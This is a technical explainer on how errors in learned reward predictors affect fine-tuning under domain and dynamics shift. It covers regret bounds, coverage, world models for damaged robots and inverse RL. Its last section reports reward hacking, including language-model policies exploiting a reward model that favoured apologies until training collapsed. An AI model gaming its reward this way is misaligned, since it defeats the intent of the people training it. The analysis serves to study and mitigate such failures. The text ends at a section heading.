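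Errors caused by domain shift seem unlikely to be potential-based shaping. Suppose glare adds 0.1 to the predicted reward whenever the gripper is in one corner of the table. With γ = 0.99, this would be shaping only if the corner had a potential of −10 relative to the rest of the table. The predictor would then also have to subtract 9.9 when the gripper entered the corner and add 10 when it left. A predictor that scores one image at a time will instead add 0.1 for every step the gripper stays in the corner.

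### The horizon bound

A reward predictor with low squared error can still rank policies incorrectly. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function with tiny values and its exact negative are numerically close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose two states have true rewards of 0.02 and −0.02. Predicting −0.02 and 0.02 reverses their order with a squared error of 0.0016 per state, while predicting 0.2 and −0.2 preserves the order with a squared error about twenty times as large.

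The reversed predictions cannot cost much, though, because so little true reward is at stake. To make this precise, suppose the predictor is wrong by at most e at every state and action that a policy visits. The error in the policy's predicted return is then at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

The policy with the highest predicted return may not have the highest true return. At worst, the predictor underrates the best policy's return by e/(1 − γ) and overrates the chosen policy's return by the same amount. The chosen policy's true return is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best policy's. This shortfall is called regret.

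If each predicted reward is off by at most e = 0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the predicted return can be wrong by up to 5 and the regret can be up to 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the policy may lose 10 per cent of it. The regret can reach 10 when, for example, a robot can stay in a place worth 0.60 per step or one worth 0.50, and the predictor scores both at 0.55. If fine-tuning settles on the worse place, the robot loses 0.10 per step, or 10 in discounted return.

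By the same reasoning, the true return must have risen if the predicted return has risen by more than 2e/(1 − γ). In the example, a predicted gain of 15 guarantees a true gain of at least 5, but a predicted gain of 8 does not guarantee any improvement.

Removing the harmless part of the error first makes these limits much tighter. Suppose the true reward r lies between 0 and 1 and the predictions are 0.5r + 0.1, plus or minus a scatter of 0.02. The largest raw error is 0.42, at r = 1, which gives a nearly useless regret bound of 84. But in a task of fixed length, the scaling by 0.5 and the shift of 0.1 are harmless, so only the scatter matters. Dividing the scatter by k = 0.5 converts it to the scale of the true reward, giving an error of 0.04 and a regret bound of 8.

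Conservative predictions, which compress the scores, are harmless only if the scatter shrinks in proportion, because the effective error is the scatter divided by k. If k were 0.1 and the scatter still 0.02, the effective error would be 0.2 and the regret bound 40. Wang and colleagues saw both compression and wider scatter on target images, and each makes the effective error larger.

### Linear and quadratic growth

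The horizon bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Wang and colleagues cite quadratic growth for errors in action, a result from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which studies policies that learn by copying an expert's actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, by the smaller of H and εH², where H is the number of steps and ε is the probability of choosing the wrong action.

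With ε = 0.001, this limit is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps, so the policy could lose all its reward in the longer task. A reward error of 0.001 allows an undiscounted regret of only 0.2 in the shorter task and 2 in the longer one. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that if the learner knows the dynamics, the quadratic growth can be reduced to H to the power 1.5, which is the best achievable.

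This comparison makes reward prediction look safer than it is. ε is the probability of a wrong action while e is the size of a reward error, so equal values do not mean equal accuracy. More importantly, Ross and Bagnell measure the error rate only on states the expert visits. The horizon bound avoids quadratic growth by requiring the predictor to be accurate on all states the fine-tuned policy will visit, and those states are not known before fine-tuning.

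Suppose people check the predictor on the zero-shot policy's attempts in the target domain and find no error above 0.05. The policy never entered one corner of the table, where the true reward is 0 but the predicted reward is 0.9. The relevant e is then 0.9, which gives a regret bound of 180, although the return can't exceed 100. If the best spot elsewhere is worth 0.8 per step and the predictor scores it correctly, fine-tuning will favour the corner and give up a return of 80. Errors on states that the best policy visits also matter. If the predictor scores the best spot at 0.1, the robot may never learn to go there. Pessimism, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar states, can guard against overestimates like the one in the corner but may make underestimates like the one at the best spot worse.

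### The coverage coefficient

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the assumption of accuracy everywhere with a condition on coverage. They study language models, with true and predicted rewards between 0 and 1. Their bound starts from the predictor's mean squared error on the question–answer pairs that trained it:

|average predicted reward − average true reward| ≤ C × √(mean squared error)

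Both averages are over the current policy's answers. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how far these answers and their questions differ from the training pairs. To find it, take the probability of each pair under the current policy and divide it by the pair's probability in the training data. Call this ratio w. Then

C = √(average of w² over the training data)

C is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on pairs that were rare in training. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as the average over the training data of w times the error. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares.

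A mean squared error of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1. Suppose fine-tuning narrows the policy to some fraction of the training pairs and keeps their relative frequencies. C is then 1 divided by the square root of that fraction:

| Fraction of training pairs the policy still produces | Coverage coefficient | Largest error in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4% | 5 | 0.5 |
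| 1% | 10 | 1.0 |

The guarantee in the last row is empty, because rewards between 0 and 1 can never be wrong by more than 1. The danger is real, not just a weakness of the proof. A predictor that is perfect on 99 per cent of the training pairs and off by 1 on the rest has a mean squared error of 0.01. If those errors are false positives, fine-tuning will push the policy towards those pairs, and the average predicted reward could eventually be 1 while the average true reward is 0.

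A guarantee about which of two policies is better fails sooner, because the predictor may underestimate one and overestimate the other. If C is 5 for both, the two errors can add up to 1.

A predictor can still be good when the guarantee is empty. Suppose the policy gives 1 per cent of its probability to an answer that had a one-in-a-million chance in the training data and otherwise behaves as before. This pushes C to about 10. Yet even if the predictor is completely wrong about that answer, it adds only 0.01 to the average error, and the total cannot exceed about 0.11. The KL divergence here is about 0.08, so C can be large even when the divergence is small. C is always at least e^(KL/2), so it must be large when the divergence is large. For example, a divergence of 4.6 from the training data means a C of about 10 or more.

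Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in questions (domain shift) and one for the change in answers (policy-induced shift). The question factor is fixed before fine-tuning begins. The answer factor starts at 1 if the initial policy produced the training answers, and it grows as the policy changes. Because the factors multiply, two moderate shifts can produce a severe one. If the question factor is 2 and the answer factor is 5, the product is 10, and a mean squared error of 0.01 again gives no guarantee.

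A KL penalty limits the second factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula that Huang and colleagues use implies that the best policy under a KL weight β makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the initial model. The factor for answers is then at most e^(1/(2β)), which is 1.6 for β = 1 but 148 for β = 0.1. A light penalty therefore provides no useful guarantee.

The bound also requires that everything the policy encounters had some chance of appearing in the training data. Otherwise w divides by zero and C is infinite. Answers easily meet this condition because a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, but new questions may violate it. Images from a real camera almost certainly violate it, since a simulator would never produce them. For a robot, it would be more useful to start from the squared error on labelled target images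 that the zero-shot policy collected. C would then measure only how far fine-tuning had moved the policy from those images. For discounted returns, the same proof gives a bound of C × √(mean squared error)/(1 − γ), where C compares the states and actions that the policies visit.

More practice in the target domain does not reduce this error. In Tang and colleagues' full result, sampling more questions and answers shrinks the random error in estimating the average reward, but the term with C stays the same. Reducing that term requires a more accurate predictor, or labels on answers closer to those the policy now gives.

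### Maximum-entropy training and reward errors

The protection that Wang and colleagues expected from SAC's entropy bonus rests on a theorem about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family of methods to which SAC belongs. Eysenbach and Levine prove that these methods also maximize the worst-case return over a certain set of reward functions. Their theorem assumes that rewards are finite, that the policy gives every action a positive probability and that the weight on entropy is 1. Under these assumptions,

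lowest expected return over the set = expected return on the training reward + entropy bonus

In fine-tuning, the training reward is the predicted one. The theorem therefore protects the policy only if the true reward belongs to the set.

Eysenbach and Levine describe the set informally as rewards that are not too much smaller than the training reward. Their appendix gives an explicit version for any entropy weight α. With a finite number of actions, each true reward must equal the predicted reward plus some amount u that is never negative, and in every state

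sum over actions of e^(−u/α) ≤ 1

The predictor may therefore underestimate the true reward but never overestimate it. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues object in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) that robustness to increases in reward has little use. Even a perfect predictor fails the condition, because u would be 0 for every action and the sum would equal the number of actions. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a return of 1.06, but the policy earns only 0.88 if the predictions are correct.

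Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a more useful set by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy that chooses all actions equally often. This leads to the same trained policy. Let Δ be the predicted reward minus the true reward, and let π₀ be the probability of an action under the reference policy. The condition in each state is now

sum over actions of π₀ × e^(Δ/α) ≤ 1

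If the condition holds, the policy's true return is at least its predicted return minus the penalty. A perfect predictor meets the condition. A predictor that overestimates one action can also meet it if it underestimates another action in the same state by enough. With two actions and α = 0.5, an overestimate of 0.2 for one action requires an underestimate of at least 0.34 for the other. If the overestimate is 0.35 or more, no underestimate is large enough.

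Some systematic errors from domain shift satisfy this condition. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and a conservative predictor scores them at 0.5 and 0.2. The sum is 0.77, so the true reward is in the set. If glare instead adds 0.1 to the predicted reward of every action in some state, the sum is 1.22 and the true reward is outside the set. An error that comes from the image tends to raise or lower the scores of all actions in that state together, so there are usually no underestimates to offset the overestimates. The theorem therefore covers many cases in which the predictor underestimates the reward, but not the systematic overestimates that a policy can learn to exploit.

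The experiments give the broader claim only limited support. Eysenbach and Levine tested trained policies on the worst-case reward from their theorem in four simulated control tasks, and only maximum-entropy training did well. But maximum-entropy training maximizes the expected return on that same reward, so this result was nearly guaranteed. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) tested the claim more directly in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. They trained SAC on deliberately altered rewards in two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a running cheetah, then measured the true reward. Some entropy was better than none, but too much lowered performance. Because they designed the alterations, the test does not show how SAC handles errors caused by a change of domain.

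An entropy bonus can reduce the loss from a prediction error in a single choice. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.8, which the predictor gets right, and another has a true reward of 0, which the predictor puts at 1. A policy that only maximizes predicted reward always takes the second action and earns nothing. With an entropy bonus of weight α = 0.5, the policy takes the second action only 60 per cent of the time and earns 0.32 on average.

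The protection disappears when the error persists over many steps. Suppose the robot chooses once between two places and then stays there. One gives a reward of 0.8 per step, which the predictor gets right, and the other gives 0, which the predictor scores as 1. With γ = 0.99, the false advantage of 0.2 per step adds up to 20, which is 40 times the weight on entropy, so the policy chooses the worthless place almost every time.

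## When the dynamics change rather than the appearance

When a rover's wheel jams, its sensor readings still resemble those from training and only the effects of its actions change, so a reward predictor should stay more accurate than it would after a change of appearance. The policy still has to learn new behaviour, and a damaged robot cannot practise for millions of steps. Several recent methods therefore train the policy mostly in a learned simulation, which they correct with a little experience from the target domain. A frozen reward predictor supplies the rewards.

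### How a world model trains a policy

A world model is a set of neural networks that predicts the consequences of actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes the design of DreamerV3, on which much of this work builds. DreamerV3 makes its predictions in a compact summary of the situation, the latent state, which has two parts: h is a memory of what has happened so far, and z describes the current observation. The main components are:

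- The transition model computes the next memory from the current latent state and the action, h′ = f(h, z, a). From h′ it predicts z′ before the next observation arrives.
- The encoder computes the actual z′ from h′ and the next observation.
- The reward head predicts the reward from h′ and z′.
- A decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state, and a further head predicts whether the episode will continue.

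In the source domain, these networks all learn together from recorded experience. The loss includes errors in the reconstructed observation, the predicted reward and the predicted end of the episode. It also includes the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over z′ and the transition model's prediction, which is small when the two are close.

The policy then learns without interacting with the environment. Starting from a latent state taken from real experience, the policy chooses an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the reward head scores that state. Repeating this produces an imagined trajectory, and the policy and its critic train on many such trajectories. PRFT applied its predictor to real steps, but here the reward head scores predicted states. A score can therefore be wrong because the reward head's estimate is inaccurate or because the transition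 model predicted a state that would never have occurred.

The benefit of starting fine-tuning with a reward predictor depends on the task. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) gave some agents a reward predictor before fine-tuning and made others learn it from true rewards during fine-tuning. Having the predictor from the start made little difference to simulated walking robots, which earn some reward at almost every step, but it helped a robot arm that earned reward only in particular places.

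### Adapting damaged space robots

Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, tested whether a robot could recover from hardware damage with no reward signal at all. They built three simulated tasks and broke something in each:

| Task | Damage | Steps per second | Steps in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover crossing an obstacle course | Front-right wheel locked, both steering and drive | 25 | 90,000 |
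| Spacecraft following a moving target | 3 of 12 thrusters dead | 10 | 36,000 |
| Robot arm driving a bolt into a nut | Screwdriver mount bent by 15 degrees | 50 | 180,000 |

Before the damage, Orsula and colleagues trained the world model and policy for 20 million steps across 512 parallel simulations, with true reward available. The simulations varied gravity, friction and mass and added random disturbances, so that the reward head would train on a wide range of states. After the damage, they froze the encoder, the decoder and both prediction heads. Within the world model, only the transition model kept learning, at a tenth of its earlier learning rate, from 60 minutes of a single robot's experience. The policy retrained in imagination throughout, with 2,048 updates per real step, up from 32 during pre-training.

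The zero-shot policy failed on all three tasks. An agent that adapted with the true reward recovered quickly and nearly matched one retrained from scratch on the damaged robot. The agent without rewards also improved quickly at first, but it stayed below the true-reward agent on every task. Its performance then became volatile and declined, most clearly for the spacecraft and the screwdriver.

The early recovery shows that the frozen head still carried useful information about the task. Using it is harder, because an operator without a reward signal cannot tell when performance peaks and therefore when to stop. The experiment was also small, with only three runs per task, all starting from the same pre-trained models, and was done entirely in simulation.

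### Latent drift and other explanations for the decay

Orsula and colleagues think the latent state drifted away from the one the reward head had trained on. The head's weights were frozen, but it takes in the memory h, which comes from the transition model, and that model was changing. The encoder also takes h as an input, so its output z could change even for the same sensor reading.

Suppose the head multiplies one number in h by 0.5, and that before the damage this number was 1.6 when the rover drove at the right speed and 0.4 when it crawled. The predicted rewards were 0.8 and 0.2. If further training changes the number to 1.2 at the right speed and 1.4 at a crawl, the predicted rewards become 0.6 and 0.7, and the policy learns to crawl. The adaptation loss would not reveal the problem, because it only measures how well the transition model's prediction of z matches the encoder's output,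 and nothing in it ties h to its former meaning.

This account is plausible, but Orsula and colleagues inferred the drift from the performance curves and did not measure it. One could measure it by running recordings from before the damage through the updated model and checking whether the predicted rewards had changed. Comparison with the agent given true reward cannot distinguish a drifting representation from a policy that had learned to exploit a stable but inaccurate reward head, because fresh rewards would correct either problem. With 2,048 policy updates per step, the policy had plenty of opportunity to learn to exploit the head.

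In the screwdriver task, the damage may change the relation between observation and reward as well as the dynamics. The agent observes its own joints and the pose of the bolt. A 15-degree bend in a 20 cm tool moves the tip about 5 cm for the same joint angles. If the reward depends on the tip's position and the head infers that position from the joints, the head will predict high reward for the wrong pose even if the latent state never drifts.

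Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, used a design that largely prevents drift. Their latent state has no memory and depends only on the current observation, so a frozen encoder always treats the same observation in the same way. They also freeze the transition model and train a small network to correct it:

corrected prediction = softmax(û + ê)

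Here û is the frozen model's output for the next latent state, ê is the correction, and softmax turns their sum into probabilities. The method, ReDRAW, learns the correction from recorded steps without rewards, and the old reward head scores the imagined trajectories. Lanier and colleagues tested ReDRAW on four simulated tasks with altered physics, such as added wind or reversed actions, using 40,000 recorded steps for each. Performance rose and stayed high through 3 million updates. They also tested it on a small wheeled robot with reversed controls. After learning from about 17 minutes of human driving, ReDRAW was the only method they tried that completed laps.

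These results fit the drift account, but one comparison points to another cause. Lanier and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole transition model of the same memoryless design, again with the encoder frozen. The latent state for a given observation could not drift in this version, yet performance still eventually declined, which they attribute to overfitting. A transition model that fits a small set of recordings too closely makes poor predictions elsewhere, and the reward head then scores states that the robot will never reach. Something similar may have happened to the space robots, which also had little data.

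ReDRAW needs good data from the target domain, but it doesn't need rewards. In the simulated tests, the data came from an expert policy that could already do the altered task, and data from random actions was only sometimes enough. If no such expert exists, the robot has to collect its own data, as the space robots did.

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the system gather its own data and still saw no general collapse. Their reward head takes only the output of a frozen encoder, and only the transition model learns. They use a planner instead of a trained policy. At each decision, the planner tries 256 candidate action sequences in the world model, refines them over six rounds, carries out the first five actions of the best plan and plans again from a new camera image. Across eight changes of dynamics in four simulated environments, the average best score rose from 0.267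 with the frozen model to 0.678, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score would not show a late decline, but the average over all 500 episodes also rose, to 0.571.

The planner may account for part of this stability. It plans only 25 steps ahead and starts each plan from a real observation, so an error in the reward head can spoil one plan but cannot build up in a policy's weights. Training a policy on the same model and reward head would have isolated the planner's effect, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

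They also report that the adapted model's prediction error fell by 83 per cent on average. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) found that such a figure is a poor guide to control. Their robot arm pushed a box containing a hidden weight, which shifted its centre of mass to the right. Their planner scores predicted states by their similarity to an image of the goal, so it needs no reward head. The frozen model never succeeded on the real robot, while a correction learned from three episodes succeeded in 90 per cent of 30 runs.

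In simulation, Suliga and colleagues also trained a correction on an ordinary box and applied it to the weighted one. It achieved 95 per cent of the reduction in prediction error that a correction trained on the weighted box achieved for the side camera, and 72 per cent for the wrist camera. But the robot succeeded only 6 per cent of the time with the ordinary correction, compared with 72 per cent with the one trained on the weighted box. Most of the error that the ordinary correction removed evidently had little to do with how the box turned when pushed. Prediction error is one of the few things an operator can monitor without a reward in the target domain, and it can fall substantially even when the robot still usually fails at the task.

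### A legged robot with a known reward formula

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tuned a policy inside an adapted dynamics model, but used a hand-written reward formula instead of a learned predictor. The two-legged robot weighs about 19 kg and had to walk with a 15 kg load or on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The formula has terms for following the commanded speed, staying upright and using little effort. It stays the same in the target domain, and its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and height, whose meaning cannot drift as a latent state's can.

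The real robot cannot measure all of these quantities. It senses its joints and tilt, but not its forward speed or the forces on its feet. A separate branch of the dynamics model learns to predict the missing quantities in simulation, where they are available, and Dai and colleagues freeze this branch before adapting the rest of the model. The reward formula is therefore known, but some of its inputs are predicted.

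One term shows how much this matters. For commanded speeds up to 1 metre per second, the robot earns

1.5 × e^(−(speed error)² / 0.25)

Under the heavy load, the unadapted model's predictions of forward speed were typically off by 0.49 metres per second. For a robot walking at exactly the right speed, an error of that size would reduce the reward's speed term from 1.5 to 0.57. After adaptation the typical error was 0.11, which would reduce the term only to 1.43. Over whole episodes, the adapted model's predicted returns had a correlation with the true returns of 0.85 under the load and 0.88 on the slippery surface.

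To adapt the model, Dai and colleagues collected about 30 minutes of data per condition from 20 different versions of the policy, including unfinished ones. The variety matters because a model trained on one policy's data can be badly wrong about another's. In one simulated test, such a model predicted steady walking for a policy that fell over immediately.

They then froze the model and fine-tuned the policy inside it, with a penalty for uncertainty. Several prediction heads each estimate the next state, and the more they disagree, the lower the reward. This discourages the policy from seeking out states where the model may be wrong. The next table gives success rates in simulation. The standard version used a penalty weight of 1 and imagined trajectories of 100 steps.

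| Version | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Penalty ten times as large | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| Trajectories of 10 steps | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| Trajectories of 1,000 steps | 71.4% | 12.6% |

The length of the imagined trajectories mattered more than the penalty. Over 1,000 steps, small errors in the predicted state accumulate until the policy is training on events that could not happen, and a correct reward formula does not fix this. Too large a penalty was also harmful, because it kept the policy close to behaviour the model could already predict.

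On the real robot, the original policy failed in all five trials under each condition. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials.

The known formula may not explain why Dai and colleagues avoided the decay that Orsula and colleagues saw, because the two studies differ in several other ways. Dai and colleagues collected varied data once and then stopped changing the model, while the space robots' model kept changing throughout. Neither group tested its own set-up with the other kind of reward.

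### Rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour

So far the reward has come from measurements or from a formula. Sometimes neither is available, even in the source domain, but an expert can demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, or nearly optimal. This reward may carry over to a new setting where copying the expert's actions would fail. For instance, a reward inferred from a human driver might suit a different car even if the same turns of the steering wheel do not.

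The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons, arrives in a room, collects a reward there, and the episode ends. In the source domain, button 1 leads to room X and button 2 to room Y. The true reward is 1 for being in room X. An alternative reward gives 1 for pressing button 1 and nothing for either room:

| | Pressing button 1 | Pressing button 2 | Being in room X | Being in room Y |
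|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the source domain, both rewards give a return of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2. An expert would behave identically under either, so no number of demonstrations would show which one the expert is optimizing. If someone crosses the wires in the target domain so that button 1 leads to room Y, button 2 becomes the better choice under the true reward. A policy trained on the alternative reward still presses button 1 and gets a true return of 0.

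The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 for room X and 0 elsewhere. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the ambiguity for an expert who maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

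r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

makes the observed policy π optimal. The demonstrations therefore leave one free number per state. The average in the last term depends on the dynamics, which is why a choice of v that does no harm in the source can change the best policy in the target.

Restricting the form of the reward can reduce the ambiguity. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's and derives a reward from its output. The classifier has a built-in shaping term, so the rest can be a reward that depends only on the state. In the example, such a reward cannot favour a button, so it has to favour room X.

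This restriction fails if the true reward depends on the action, for example because some movements use more energy. It also requires that the expert's actions affect which state comes next. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a two-state setting where the expert's actions have no effect on the probabilities of the next state. The true reward depends only on the state, but the expert has no reason to prefer any action, so the negative of the true reward explains the behaviour equally well. In a new setting where actions do affect the next state, a policy trained on that negative reward steers toward the worse state.

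### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Demonstrations from a second setting can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose an expert also demonstrates the button task with the wires crossed. Let p be the reward for pressing button 1 minus that for pressing button 2, and q the reward for room X minus that for room Y. The entropy bonus makes the expert sometimes press the worse button, and how often it does so shows the difference in return between the two buttons. That difference is p + q = 1 with the original wiring and p − q = −1 with the crossed wiring. The only solution is p = 0 and q = 1, which is the true reward up to constants that do not affect the choice.

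Rolland and colleagues prove a general condition for when this works. Two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if no non-constant shaping term fits both sets of dynamics. With S states, the test is whether a matrix built from the two settings' transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2S − 1. They also point out that no number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, because adding any reward for good weather doesn't affect what an expert does. That ambiguity is harmless as long as the policy in the target domain cannot influence the weather either.

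The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies, but in practice the number of demonstrations is limited. Suppose the second setting has the original wiring, but each button leads to the wrong room 2 per cent of the time. The equations are then p + q = 1 and p + 0.96q = 0.96. They still have a single solution, so the setting passes the test. But finding q requires dividing the difference between the two measurements by 0.04. If each measurement is off by 0.02, q can be off by 1, and a reward that depends only on the buttons fits both experts to within the measurement error. With crossed wires, the same errors change q by at most 0.02.

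Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ between the sets of shaping terms that the two settings allow. The angle is zero when the rank test fails and can be at most 90 degrees. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, a policy trained on it in any new dynamics falls short of the best by at most

constant × ε / sin²(θ/2)

At 10 degrees this bound is about 66 times as large as at 90 degrees. With demonstrations from only one setting, transfer is guaranteed only to similar dynamics. The constant can be enormous because it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) under the usual entropy bonus. The result is more useful for deciding where to collect demonstrations than for predicting how well a robot will perform.

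In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for making that decision. Changing the friction or layout of a test environment often takes little effort, while demonstrations take up an expert's time. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available setting in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the setting expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the shortfall in return then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, and that this rate does not depend on how many settings are available.

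In a test with 100 small mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The version that starts with a round of collection, which the proof requires, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders aimlessly in such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same, which rules out many alternative rewards.

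The method cannot learn about parts of the reward that none of the available settings reveal. Villin and colleagues inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in a very uneven set of ten settings, then tested them on 1,000 unseen settings. The worst-case shortfall was 0.126 when the method chose the settings, 0.196 when it used them in turn and 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one setting. All the experiments used environments with at most 49 states and simulated experts that matched the method's assumptions exactly. Human experts would not match them exactly, and Skalse and Abate warn that a wrong model of how behaviour relates to preferences can produce a wrong reward.

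### Why measured rewards are less ambiguous

A predictor trained by regression on measured rewards avoids this ambiguity wherever it has data. In the button example, the simulator records a reward of 0 for pressing button 1 and 1 for being in room X. The alternative reward is wrong by 1 on both, so it has a large squared error even though it explains the expert's behavior perfectly. This is a considerable advantage of training the predictor while the true reward is still available.

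A predictor trained by regression can still depend on the source dynamics because of its inputs. Suppose the simulator gives the reward on the step that leads into room X, and the predictor's inputs are the action and the observation before the step, as in PRFT. It then learns that pressing button 1 earns a reward of 1, which is true only while that button leads to room X. A predictor that scores the observation after the step avoids this error.

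A change in dynamics can also take the robot to states it never visited in the source domain, so no measurements constrain the predictor there. A rover dragging a locked wheel may slide and tilt in ways that an undamaged rover never did, so the reward head has to extrapolate.

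## How continued optimization turns reward error into lost performance

Fine-tuning changes which states the policy visits, and therefore which of the predictor's errors affect performance. An error about a state that the policy reaches once in a hundred episodes reduces performance very little at first. If the error is an overestimate, training makes the policy visit that state more often, and the loss in performance grows.

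### The feedback loop

Suppose the arm from the red-disc task practises on a real table with a frozen predictor. The best spot is worth 0.8 per step, and the predictor scores it correctly. One corner is worth 0.6, but glare makes the predictor score it at 0.9. With SAC, the policy then gets worse in the following way:

1. The policy varies its actions at random, so the gripper sometimes ends up in the corner.
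2. The predictor scores those steps 0.3 too high.
3. Updates make the actions that led to the corner more likely.
4. The replay buffer fills with steps from the corner, so later updates draw on them more often.
5. The critic spreads the overestimate to earlier states, and the policy starts to head for the corner from other parts of the table.
6. From the corner, random variation takes the gripper to positions even less like the predictor's training data. The predictor overrates some of those too, and the process repeats.

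The growth compounds. If the gripper enters the corner in 1 per cent of episodes and each round of updates doubles the odds, it will enter the corner in about 7 per cent of episodes after three rounds, 56 per cent after seven and 91 per cent after ten. Someone who checked the robot only during the first few rounds would notice almost nothing wrong.

The critic turns a small reward error per step into a much larger value error, because its training target for each step includes its own estimate for the next. If the gripper can stay in the corner and γ is 0.99, the overestimate of 0.3 per step adds up to 30. Twenty steps away, the estimated value of heading for the corner is too high by 0.99²⁰ × 30, or about 25. The policy can therefore learn the wrong behaviour in places where the predictor makes no error. Common versions of SAC train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, which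 counters random errors in the critics. But both critics learn from the same predicted rewards, so both overvalue the corner.

Language models trained with GRPO have no critic or replay buffer, but the rest of the loop is the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in some settings, answers that earned reward but failed a more reliable check were especially common among the samples whose reward had risen during training. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training can also make a robot handle the wrong object more often.

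There is also some evidence that the overestimates come from unfamiliar answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reduced the overestimation by making the policy produce fewer answers unlike the reward model's training data. Overestimates can also arise without unfamiliar answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor can have a large error close to the starting policy, which the policy can exploit just by doing more of something it already does occasionally.

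### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

Optimization favours overestimates even when the predictor has no systematic bias. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the predictor's error on each is either +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The errors average zero. But the policy picks the action with the higher prediction, and that prediction is too low only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. The average error of the chosen action is

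¾ × 0.1 − ¼ × 0.1 = +0.05

The bias grows with the number of options. In the next table, all options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

| Options compared | Average error of the highest prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

The critic has a similar problem. The policy favors whichever action the critic rates highest, and that rating goes into the critic's own training targets, so the bias builds up from step to step.

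Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than predicted, but it does not by itself make performance fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a true reward that varies between answers and an independent error, both with normal distributions. For each point of predicted reward gained by selection, the true reward rises on average by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

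If the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.1, this fraction is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The fraction is always positive, so more selection always increases true reward. For true reward to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the predictor's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

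### The overoptimization curve

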